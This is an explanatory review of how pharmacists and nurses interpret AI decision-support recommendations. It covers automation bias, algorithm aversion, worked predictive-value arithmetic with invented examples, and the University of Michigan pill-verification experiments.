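# Pharmacists and AI decision support: interpreting recommendations, automation bias, and the documentation users need

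## Where AI recommendations reach pharmacists and nurses

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. The earliest systems date from the 1970s. One, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating infections by applying rules that experts had written, as *User-Oriented Requirements for Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Sepsis* recounts. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional design, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised store of clinical knowledge and presents the result to a clinician, who makes the decision. Hospitals and pharmacies still run many tools of this sort. They now also run predictive models, which derive their output from patterns in past records, and language models, which write text.

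Pharmacists and nurses act on AI recommendations all day. Few of them helped build the software, and most cannot inspect it. Their ability to tell good advice from bad therefore affects medication safety, and that ability depends a good deal on when in the medication process the advice appears.

### One prescription, from order to monitoring

PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, divides that path into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. The US National Academies also count procuring the drug and monitoring the patient's response as steps. Little transcribing remains where doctors order electronically.

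In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman in hospital with a blood clot in her leg is already taking co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, for a urinary infection. Her doctor orders warfarin, a tablet that slows clotting. Co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause bleeding.

**Ordering.** When the doctor enters the warfarin, the prescribing software compares it with the other medicines on the chart and displays an interaction alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and proceed.

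**Pharmacist review.** The order then joins a queue in the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks that the drug and dose suit the patient. *When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026) describes machine-learning systems that screen these orders, rank them for the pharmacist's attention and, in some hospitals, suppress alerts rated as low risk. The pharmacist may therefore see a flag marking the warfarin order as unusual, or may see only that the order is low in the queue. Pharmacists also see AI-generated text. In an interview for *Pharmacy's AI-Powered Future* (Gerhards, 2026), Joel Jones, an executive at Epic, whose health-record software runs in more than 3,400 hospitals, described chart summaries written for a given specialty and a search function that lets pharmacists ask questions about the chart in ordinary language. He reported 6 million generated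 record summaries in one month, a vendor's figure for its own product, but one that gives an idea of the scale. Jones also described auto verification, in which the system releases certain medicines to nurses and patients without a pharmacist's check. The practice varies between US states and health systems, and he expects this kind of automation to grow.

A second check comes at dispensing, when a pharmacist compares the tablets in the filled bottle with the prescription. Pharmacists call this product verification. With warfarin, the obvious danger is the wrong strength, since the tablets differ mainly in colour and imprint. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* shows how an AI image match can appear on screen: a reference picture of the right tablet, a picture of the tablets in the bottle, and a plot of whether the two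 agree in imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). One version adds a histogram of the model's probabilities as an uncertainty display, which shows the model's confidence next to its recommendation.

**Administration.** On the ward, a nurse must give the right tablet to the right patient at the right time, often using a barcode scanner to check. Nurses also work with automated early warning systems, which *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* groups with medication automation as bedside technology. These systems typically combine pulse, blood pressure, breathing and other observations into a score for the risk that a patient is getting worse. If the woman starts to bleed internally, her pulse and score may rise, and the nurse then has to decide whether to withhold the evening's warfarin and call the doctor.

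**Monitoring.** Patients taking warfarin need repeated blood tests, and their dose changes with the results. *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults* describes risk predictions that help pharmacists identify the older patients who most need counselling or follow-up, and language models that extract drug information from discharge summaries and nursing records. In future, software may also contact patients itself. Jones told Gerhards that Epic and the health system Sutter are working on an AI agent for patients who check their blood pressure at home. He gave the example of the agent telephoning a patient whose monitor shows no reading.

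### What the user can check

The outputs along this path look alike on a screen, as a coloured box or a line of text, but users can check very different things in each.

A rule has the form IF a condition holds THEN do something. For example, if the chart contains warfarin and someone orders co-trimoxazole, the system shows an alert. The user can see which condition triggered it, look up the interaction in a reference work and judge whether it matters for this patient. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with kidney disease, Fanconi syndrome and cystinosis who was on modified-release potassium chloride. The prescribing system produced a high-severity alert because the dose and frequency exceeded the standard maximum. A specialist had set that dose because the child was losing potassium in the urine, but the rule took neither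 fact into account. A pharmacist could work this out because the alert showed the reason for it. Somebody must also keep rules current as guidelines and formularies change, which the article notes is difficult even for advanced organisations.

A predictive model gives the user much less to check. To build one that predicts bleeding, developers collect the records of past patients, label each as a bleed or no bleed, and let the software find the pattern that best separates the two groups. *An artificial intelligence toolkit for pharmacy* (2025), from the International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP), notes that labelling a medical event often takes judgement, that people may interpret the same data differently, and that this affects the model's output. The pharmacist sees something like "bleeding risk 18%", with no reference entry to look up. The only support for that number is the model's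 measured performance on other patients: how often its flags pointed to a real problem (its positive predictive value), and whether about 18 in 100 patients with that score bled (its calibration). The woman's own case cannot show whether the estimate was right, because 18% may have been correct even if she does not bleed.

Some of these tools are more opaque than others. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke-risk score, adds up points for factors such as age and blood pressure, so a pharmacist can redo the sum and catch a wrong entry. Whether the points suit the local patients has to be tested by measuring the score's performance. Deep-learning models are the most opaque. FIP calls them black boxes because the model cannot provide an explanation of how it reached a conclusion, and neither can its user. Pill-image matches typically come from deep-learning models too, but the pharmacist has the tablet in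 view and can compare the imprint directly. The pharmacist can therefore catch a wrong match on the spot, but not a wrong bleeding risk, which limits how far findings about pill images apply to risk scores.

Language models pose a different problem, because their text can be easy to read and still be false. FIP warns that they can hallucinate, producing plausible but incorrect or fabricated output, including treatment advice. In a generated summary, the sentence "warfarin stopped in March after a stomach bleed" reads the same whether or not the chart records a bleed. The pharmacist can check the chart, but the summary was meant to save that work, and nothing in the summary shows when an item has been left out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, also raises the concern that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than the output deserves. The review calls this plausible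 but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

In practice, rule-based systems and predictive models are used together. When a predictive model suppresses some of a rule-based system's alerts, the pharmacist can still read every alert that appears but can't see why the others were suppressed.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and therefore to check less. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition from human-factors research, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pharmacist who used to look up kidney function for every new anticoagulant order, but stops doing so for orders that the system has marked low risk, shows the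 bias even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Skipping the check can lead to two kinds of error.

An omission error is a problem missed because the system did not flag it. Suppose the woman's family doctor had prescribed the co-trimoxazole, and the hospital chart did not list it. No interaction alert appears, so the pharmacist assumes there is no problem and approves the warfarin. Asking the patient would have revealed the antibiotic. The editorial by Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues centers on this mechanism. They argue that when a system interrupts only a few orders, clinicians may come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. The argument is conceptual, and the editorial offers no data of its own.

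A commission error is a wrong action taken because the system advised it. If the pharmacist in the potassium case had accepted the alert and cut the dose, the child would have received too little of a necessary medicine. The term can mislead because a commission error often involves *not* giving a drug. Lyell and colleagues, for example, count withholding a safe medicine after a false alert as a commission error, while nurses commonly call any missed dose an omission, whatever the cause. In decision support, the terms have a narrower meaning that depends on whether the person erred by following the system's advice or by relying on the absence of an alert.

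Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and attributed it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a pharmacy's pill-recognition system might misread a worn imprint on Monday. On Thursday it correctly reports a mismatch, because the bottle holds 5 mg warfarin tablets and the label calls for 1 mg, but the pharmacist dismisses the warning as another glitch. The idea may not apply in every setting. Dietvorst and his co-authors studied volunteers forecasting outcomes such as the success of business students, and *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which reviews the later literature, concludes that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable.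 A pharmacist who overrides alerts that are nearly always irrelevant is also not showing algorithm aversion, because those alerts warrant little weight.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A pharmacist who acts on the interaction alert for the warfarin, and who leaves the child's potassium order unchanged despite the dose alert, relies appropriately both times. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish appropriate reliance from agreement and from trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. A person can trust a system but seldom use it, or distrust it but have to use it. If a tool gives correct advice on 95 of 100 orders, a pharmacist who accepts all of it will have 100% agreement and 95% accuracy without catching any of the five errors. A study that reports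 only one of those figures therefore gives little evidence of whether its participants could tell good advice from bad.

### The pharmacist as a check, the nurse at the bedside

Pharmacists review prescriptions to catch other people's mistakes, whereas most discussion of decision support assumes a clinician who receives help with their own decision. The value of the pharmacist's review depends on its independence. Suppose a prescriber misses one dangerous interaction in ten, and a pharmacist who checks separately also misses one in ten. About one in a hundred then gets past both. If both rely only on alerts from the same software, any interaction missing from its rules gets past both every time.

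Pharmacists are also beginning to check the software itself. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial of August 2026, says that they may have to verify medication recommendations from AI systems and govern those systems. The proposal makes sense given their training, but they have little time for the work. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* lists high workload, fatigue and multitasking among the causes of dispensing errors, and a pharmacist under those conditions has good reason to welcome a tool that makes most orders look finished.

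A community pharmacist often has only the prescription and the shop's own dispensing history, without the diagnosis, laboratory results or a record of medicines supplied by other pharmacies. A hospital pharmacist sees more, but medication changes are common at admission, transfer and discharge, and decision support at these points works only as well as the information shared, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. The software and the pharmacist may well be relying on the same incomplete list. In that case, rechecking the screen will not help, and the pharmacist has to telephone someone or ask the patient.

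A nurse, by contrast, is with the patient, which is a real advantage in judging an alarm. The nurse can see that the patient is pale and confused, or that an alarming pulse reading comes from a loose sensor, and has often entered the observations from which the software calculated the score. But the nurse has to respond immediately while caring for several other patients, usually by giving the drug, withholding it or calling for help. A nurse may still notice a pharmacist's mistake before giving a dose, but once a hospital nurse has given the dose, nobody can stop it and only monitoring is left to limit the harm.

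Measuring how often pharmacists and nurses follow wrong advice requires knowing that the advice was wrong and what the same people would have done without it, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in a working pharmacy. General research on human–AI decisions is a poor substitute for studies of pharmacists and nurses, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Research on what training changes has to separate gains in knowledge or confidence from gains in the ability to reject a bad recommendation. Research also still has to establish which documented facts about a system's design, data and rationale a pharmacist or nurse can use, and whether having them changes any decision about a patient.

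## How to read a recommendation, and why people stop checking

Any system that screens medication orders will raise some false alarms and miss some errors. The number of each depends on both the model and the orders it screens. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper and helps explain why people stop checking.

### What a flag is worth

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy receives 1,000 orders, and 20 of them contain a serious error, a base rate of 2%. A model screens every order. Its sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, is 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20 errors and misses two. Its specificity, the share of sound orders it leaves unflagged, is also 90%, so it leaves 882 of the 980 sound orders unflagged and flags the other 98 by mistake. The pharmacist therefore sees 116 flags, of which 18 are correct, a positive predictive value of 15.5%.

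Here fewer than one flag in six is right, although "90% sensitivity" is easily read as meaning that nine in ten are. Sound orders outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false flags than true ones. The flag is still useful because a flagged order has a 15.5% chance of containing a serious error, compared with 2% for all orders. That is enough to justify checking the order closely, but not cancelling it unread.

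The value of a flag changes when the same model screens different orders or when someone changes its settings. The figures below are invented, and each row covers 1,000 orders.

| Setting | Orders with an error | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Flags that are right | Positive predictive value | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 90% | 90% | 116 | 18 | 15.5% | 2 |
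| Lower-risk clinic | 10 | 90% | 90% | 108 | 9 | 8.3% | 1 |
| High-risk ward | 100 | 90% | 90% | 180 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 95% | 80% | 215 | 19 | 8.8% | 1 |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 60% | 99% | 22 | 12 | 55% | 8 |

The first three rows show the same model, with only the base rate changed. A flag is right half the time on the high-risk ward but about one time in twelve in the clinic. A pharmacist who covers both should not treat the flags alike, even though they look the same on the screen.

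The last two rows concern the threshold. A predictive model usually gives each order a score, and somebody decides how high the score must be before the system shows a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. Raising it removes most of the false alarms but increases the missed errors from two to eight. A supplier can therefore make a system look much better to its users by raising the threshold, because they see fewer false alarms and don't see the additional missed errors.

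### Calibration, and what happens at a new site

When a system shows a probability instead of a plain flag, the user also needs to know whether the model is calibrated, so that about 10 in every 100 orders given a 10% chance of error contain one. A model can rank orders well without being calibrated. If a model doubled every probability, the riskiest orders would still be at the top of the queue, but a pharmacist who took the numbers literally would overestimate the risk of every order.

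A model can lose its calibration when it is moved to another hospital, even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose the model in the original example displays "15.5%" beside each flag, which is correct there. If the lower-risk clinic installs it, only 8.3% of flags will be right, so the displayed figure will be nearly double the true rate.

Sensitivity and specificity can fall as well. The new site may record weights in different units, use drugs that were rare in the training data, or leave blank a field that the model depends on, and the screen may look the same as before. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable model may keep making confident but wrong predictions when it is given data unlike its training data, and how a busy clinician may not question them.

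A tool can perform poorly for a long time without anyone noticing. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a later validation across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes (sensitivity 33%), and about 88% of its alerts were false (positive predictive value 12%). Its specificity was 83%. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The review attributes the delay in noticing this to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, which leaves them unable to judge calibration across a population.

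In the invented example, if the model's positive predictive value is 15.5%, nearly one pharmacist in five will see ten false flags in their first ten. If the value is 8.3%, about two in five will. Ten false alarms in a row are therefore weak evidence about which model a pharmacist has, though they may well be enough to put someone off it. To tell which model they have, pharmacists need to see results pooled from many users.

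### The orders without a flag

The calculations so far cover only the model. A pharmacist also reviews the orders, and may review them differently when the model is in use.

Suppose that the pharmacist, working alone, catches 70% of serious errors, or 14 of the 20. With the model running, the pharmacist looks harder at flagged orders and catches 95% of the errors among them. Unflagged orders get a glance, and the pharmacist catches only 20% of the errors there. If *s* is the model's sensitivity, the pair catches this share of all errors:

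0.95*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*)

At 90% sensitivity, the pharmacist and model together catch an average of 17.5 errors out of 20, or 87.5%. Compared with working alone, the pharmacist catches 4.5 more errors among the flagged orders and one fewer among the unflagged. This assumes that the errors the model misses are no harder to spot than the rest. The pair is clearly better overall, but a patient harmed by one of the two unflagged errors might have been safer without the model.

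The pair catches fewer errors than the pharmacist alone when the model's sensitivity is below about 67%, the value of *s* at which the formula equals 0.70. At 60%, the sensitivity in the higher-threshold row of the table, the pair catches 13 of the 20 errors. That setting had the best positive predictive value of the three thresholds, so its users would probably like it best. If an order-screening model had the sepsis tool's 33% sensitivity, the pair would catch about 9.

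The break-even point depends heavily on the 20%. If the pharmacist still caught half of the errors in unflagged orders, the model would need a sensitivity of only about 44% to be worth having. If the pharmacist checked unflagged orders as well as they did before, the model could not make the pair worse. The formula also assumes that the pharmacist's behaviour stays the same when the model changes, which is unlikely to be quite true. Someone who gets 215 flags may start to skim those too, which would lower the 95%.

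These rates are not based on measurements of order review, but breast screening provides some support for the direction of the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small, its test set contained an unusual number of AI errors, and reading an image differs from reviewing an order. Replacing 20% with 39% in the formula would lower the break-even sensitivity to about 55%.

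### Why people stop checking

If each check takes two minutes, the 884 unflagged orders in the original example would take over 29 hours to check and contain two errors, while the 116 flagged orders would take less than four hours and contain 18. Anyone short of time will concentrate on the flagged orders, which is sensible when the model is sensitive.

This is the *saved effort* account of automation bias, in which people use advice in place of their own search because it takes less effort. It predicts that people will look up less whenever advice is present, whether or not the advice is good. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found this pattern in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, and found that less checking went with more errors when the decision support was wrong. On this account, people who check less are not foolish, but they depend on the model's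 sensitivity, which they usually cannot observe.

A second tradition attributes the problem to divided attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the lax monitoring of an automated process. Earlier work had mostly treated the two topics separately. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this view, a pharmacist who is also answering the phone should miss more than one in a quiet room, and protecting people from interruptions should help.

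The evidence for that prediction is mixed when the task is a decision. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) compared studies from human-factors research and health care, and found automation bias in people who had only one task. Lyell and colleagues found in their e-prescribing experiment that interruptions did not affect automation bias errors.

Inattention does not explain every real case either. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, describes a nurse who was fetching a dose of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, from an automated dispensing cabinet. The nurse noticed that the cabinet's display did not match the medication record, but misjudged which to trust and accepted the display. The patient received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug, and by the next morning had very low blood pressure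 and a slow pulse.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and circumstances such as workload determine whether people act on that intention. People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

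Lee and See also use the word calibration, but for the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. A user's trust can be badly calibrated even when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Lee and See describe two other properties of trust, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. A pharmacist whose trust barely changes when a model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 60% has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how much trust varies between a system's functions. For example, a pharmacist might rely on a system's interaction alerts but be wary of its kidney-dose advice. A single question such as "How much do you trust the system?" cannot measure either property.

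If people learn trust from experience, they should be most likely to miss an error after a long run of correct advice. In the worked example, a pharmacist who carefully checks 100 of the unflagged orders has about a 79% chance of finding all of them sound, and may reasonably conclude that the checks are a waste of time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. A more reliable model could therefore make its users less likely to catch its rare errors.

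Experiments with doctors are consistent with the idea that people check less after a run of good advice, but they don't isolate that effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every reader had the same run of good advice at the start, so the experiment cannot show how much that run contributed. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be the way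 people take advice from any source.

Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and found almost no correlation between how much they said they trusted the answers and how often they said they checked them (r = 0.01). However, each measure was a single self-reported item, and when Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, still not statistically significant. A weak link between trust and checking could easily exist. Pyae also notes that chatbot users can often check a fact quickly, whereas many users of decision support cannot verify the advice when they must decide.

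Lyell and Coiera's review links automation bias to *verification complexity*, which is roughly how much work it takes to check whether the automation is right. They screened 890 papers, kept 40, and rated the verification complexity of each task. Where they found bias in single tasks, that complexity was high, and the work typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring. On this account, we would expect little bias when a pharmacist can compare a tablet's imprint with a reference picture at a glance, and more when judging an alert means opening the laboratory results, working out kidney function and consulting a reference. Designers could reduce that work by putting the kidney function next to the alert.

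This explanation fits the single-task findings best, but there is little research behind it in pharmacy and nursing. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and the review describes the field as fragmented. The review also included only studies whose participants could verify the automation and do the task by hand, so it leaves out the hardest case, a risk score that the user cannot check.

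Finally, people may feel that the system now shares the responsibility. PSQH describes a mental handover, in which someone passes a task to the technology along with the duty to get it right. If so, people will probably check more when they know they will have to answer for the decision. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) list emphasis on users' accountability among the factors that may reduce the bias, along with training, displayed confidence levels, and giving information instead of a recommendation.

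*Check the box!*, a hiring experiment, offers little support for that idea. Participants used an automated system to select job applicants. The researchers told some that the system made errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. On one set of detailed pages in the first task, participants warned about errors averaged 22 clicks, compared with 12 in the control group and 15 among those told they were responsible. However, individuals within each group varied by more than these differences, and on another set of pages the participants warned about errors spent less time than the controls. Being told in the instructions that you are responsible is also much weaker than a pharmacist's legal and professional responsibility, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of real accountability.

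The evidence PSQH cites conflicts on whether experience protects people from automation bias. People who are confident in their own judgement rely less on technology, but familiarity with the technology can lead people to doubt their instincts and accept its errors. A pharmacist who has worked for many years with the same software may have both that confidence and that familiarity.

### What an acceptance rate can show

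Hospitals can easily count how often staff accept a system's advice, because the software logs it, but they can't tell from the count alone whether staff accept the advice too often.

An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a pharmacist can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose that two pharmacists each act on 18 of the 116 flags in the original example, an acceptance rate of 15.5%. One acts on the 18 real errors and dismisses the 98 false alarms. The other acts on 18 false alarms and dismisses every real error. High rates are just as ambiguous. If 90% of a system's recommendations are right, a pharmacist could reach a 90% acceptance rate by accepting all the right ones and rejecting all the wrong ones, or by accepting nine in ten of each without telling them apart.

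To tell these people apart, an auditor needs an independent judgement of whether each recommendation was right, preferably from reviewers who have not seen the model's output. The auditor can then calculate how often each user accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The difference between the two rates measures how well the user distinguishes right advice from wrong. It is 100 percentage points for the first pharmacist in the 90% example and zero for the second. A low rate of accepting right advice suggests underuse and a high rate of accepting wrong advice suggests overuse, and the same user can show both.

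People also make mistakes unaided, so not every acceptance of wrong advice is automation bias. If pharmacists follow 20 of 50 wrong recommendations, but would have made the same mistake in 15 of those 50 orders without advice, then the advice accounts for about five errors, and calling all 20 automation bias would overstate it fourfold. Researchers can estimate the baseline by giving some participants no advice, or by recording each person's own judgement before the advice appears. However, the second method makes people do the check that automation bias leads them to skip. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, which makes many published rates hard to interpret.

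Two nurses may both withhold a drug after an alert, even though only one of them looked at the blood results. Their final decisions are the same, so only records of the time they spent or the pages they opened can distinguish them. It also helps to test wrong advice and missing advice separately, as Wickens, Clegg and colleagues did in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, because a person may be good at resisting bad recommendations and still miss what the system failed to flag.

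Acceptance rates leave out missing advice, since nobody can accept or reject a flag that never appeared. To find missed errors, somebody has to check unflagged orders independently, which is slow when only two in 884 are wrong. A sample of 100 would probably contain neither. Researchers can plant errors in test orders instead, but participants then see errors far more often than they would at work and may be more watchful than usual.

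## Experiments with pharmacists and medicine dispensers

Most of the experimental evidence on pharmacists and AI advice comes from one research group at the University of Michigan, which built a pill-recognition model and tested it on pharmacists in 2023 and 2024. In smaller experiments in Singapore and Shanghai, pharmacists were given a language model to help review prescriptions. In Tanzania, researchers gave drug-shop dispensers advice that a computer had picked at random.

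### The Michigan pill checks

Michigan researchers Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested pharmacists on product verification in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty licensed US pharmacists, half of whom worked in community pharmacies, compared a reference picture of the tablet with a photograph of the vial's contents and clicked "accept" or "reject". Each did a block of 100 checks with AI advice and another 100 without, with the order of the blocks randomized. They worked on their own computers while a webcam tracked their eyes.

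The researchers randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to each of two displays. The black-box display showed ticks or crosses for imprint, colour, shape and score. The uncertainty-aware display added a histogram. Both used a neural network that randomly drops some of its connections each time it runs, so its answers for the same photograph can vary slightly. The network ran 50 times on every photograph, and the histogram plotted the resulting probabilities. A single green peak meant the runs agreed, and a flat spread of colours meant they did not.

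The model normally identifies 98.46% of photographs correctly, so 100 ordinary checks would contain only one or two of its mistakes. To include more mistakes, the team deliberately used some photographs the model had misidentified. In the 100 assisted checks, 76 vials held the right tablet, and the AI advised accepting 60 of them and rejecting 16. The other 24 held a wrong tablet, and the AI advised rejecting 22 and accepting two. Reports of the experiment give the AI's accuracy as either 79% or 82%, and both figures fit this design. The AI's advice was right 82 times, but it identified the tablet correctly in only 79 of those cases. In the other three, it mistook one wrong tablet for another and still advised rejection.

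Two more papers report on the same 30 pharmacists as the accuracy paper, so the three are not independent evidence. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* covers their eye movements, and *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025) covers their trust in the AI. The accuracy and trust papers give the same ethics number and identical counts of participants by sex, workplace and years of experience. The eye-movement paper refers readers to the accuracy paper for participant details. The trial register also lists a single study of 30 people in early 2023, the University of Michigan's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice with Interpretable Machine Intelligence*.

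### Accuracy and speed

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The pharmacists saw a different set of photographs in the unaided block, so the "No AI" column has only one figure for wrong tablets and one for right tablets.

| Tablet in the vial | AI's advice | Assisted checks per pharmacist | No AI | Black-box | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
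| Wrong | Accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Without AI advice, the pharmacists accepted nearly one in five wrong tablets. When the AI correctly advised rejection, they accepted about one in 12 with the black-box display and about one in 25 with the histogram.

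The AI advised rejecting 16 correct tablets. Pharmacists in the black-box group rejected an average of three of these, and those in the uncertainty-aware group rejected about two. At the unaided error rate, they would have rejected just under one. In a pharmacy, these commission errors would usually lead to a second look or a refill, which wastes time but seldom harms anyone.

A patient is in more danger when the AI approves a wrong tablet, but the experiment provides very little evidence about this situation. Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display "acted as a safeguard" here, because 83.3% of decisions were correct compared with 76.7% for the black-box display. But the 15 pharmacists in each group saw only two such vials each, so these percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. Both groups also saw the same two vials, so the result could depend on a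 peculiarity of either photograph.

The trust paper gives another reason to doubt the safeguard. It reports that the histogram indicated high certainty when the AI approved a wrong tablet. An uncertainty display helps with mistakes made with low certainty, so it is very unlikely to have warned anyone about those two vials.

Across both groups, the pharmacists accepted 12 of the 60 wrong tablets that the AI had approved (20%), compared with 18.8% of wrong tablets when they worked alone. This shows no sign of harm from the AI's approval, but with so few decisions, the true acceptance rate for wrong tablets the AI had approved could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.

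It is also unclear which display was better overall. In 100 checks, the average pharmacist let through 2.3 wrong tablets and rejected 3.5 right ones with the black-box display, compared with 1.2 wrong tablets let through and 5.7 right ones rejected with the uncertainty-aware display. Lester and colleagues reasonably prefer the second result because a wrong tablet is worse than an unnecessary recheck. They suggest that the histogram made pharmacists doubt the AI and act more cautiously.

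That explanation doesn't easily account for most of the extra rejections, which came from the 60 correct tablets that the AI advised accepting. According to the trust paper, every histogram on those checks was a solid green bar. Nothing on the screen indicated doubt, yet the uncertainty-aware group rejected 5.9% of those tablets, compared with 0.8% in the black-box group. Seeing histograms that showed uncertainty on other checks may have made these pharmacists warier. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since the uncertainty-aware group was about seven years younger on average. The paper pools the unaided results of both groups, so readers cannot check whether one group was already more inclined to reject tablets.

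Pharmacists who saw the histogram decided faster than those who saw the black-box display. When the AI correctly advised rejecting a tablet, they took an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the black-box group. When it wrongly advised rejecting, the averages were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. The black-box display never made pharmacists faster than they were alone. The histogram made them faster except when the AI wrongly advised rejecting.

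### Where the pharmacists looked

Eye tracking showed that the pharmacists looked at the photograph of the vial about as often with the AI's advice as without it, whereas over-reliance would be expected to make them look less. They averaged 4.4 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the photograph per check unaided, 4.3 with the black-box display and 5.1 with the uncertainty-aware one. About 19–26% of their fixations went to the AI's parts of the screen, so they consulted its output while still inspecting the tablets. The result fits Lyell and Coiera's account, in which people are less prone to automation bias when checking is easy.

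Pharmacists working alone usually looked first at the reference picture, but with AI advice they looked first at the AI's output in 42% of black-box checks and 47% of uncertainty-aware checks. In about half of the uncertainty-aware checks, the histogram was also the last thing they looked at before deciding. Seeing the advice early could influence how someone sees the tablet, even if they then inspect it for just as long, and fixation counts cannot rule that out.

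Pharmacists looked at the vial photograph for longer when the advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was correct (0.81 seconds). The eye-movement paper interprets the shorter times with correct advice as a sign that users are susceptible to automation bias. However, the same figures would also arise if pharmacists noticed a conflict between the advice and the tablets and looked again. Of the 18 wrong recommendations, 16 were to reject a correct tablet, and a red cross naturally prompts a second look. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how carefully pharmacists inspect a wrong tablet marked with green ticks.

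The eye-movement paper recommends the simpler black-box display, because pharmacists shown the histogram spent longer looking at the vial (a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80). The accuracy paper favours the histogram, partly because the same pharmacists reached their decisions sooner with it. Both timing findings can be true, because the tracker captured only part of each decision. The median viewing times for all regions of the screen add up to less than two seconds, while the average decision took roughly five to nine seconds. Extra time looking at the tablets may also be worthwhile in a safety check, not simply a burden.

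### Trust after successes and failures

After every assisted check, pharmacists saw on screen whether their decision had been correct, then rated their trust in the AI from "not at all" to "completely". Their trust fell more after an AI error than it rose after a correct recommendation. Trust also fell more when the AI approved a wrong tablet than when it rejected a right one, although this difference was statistically significant only with the histogram.

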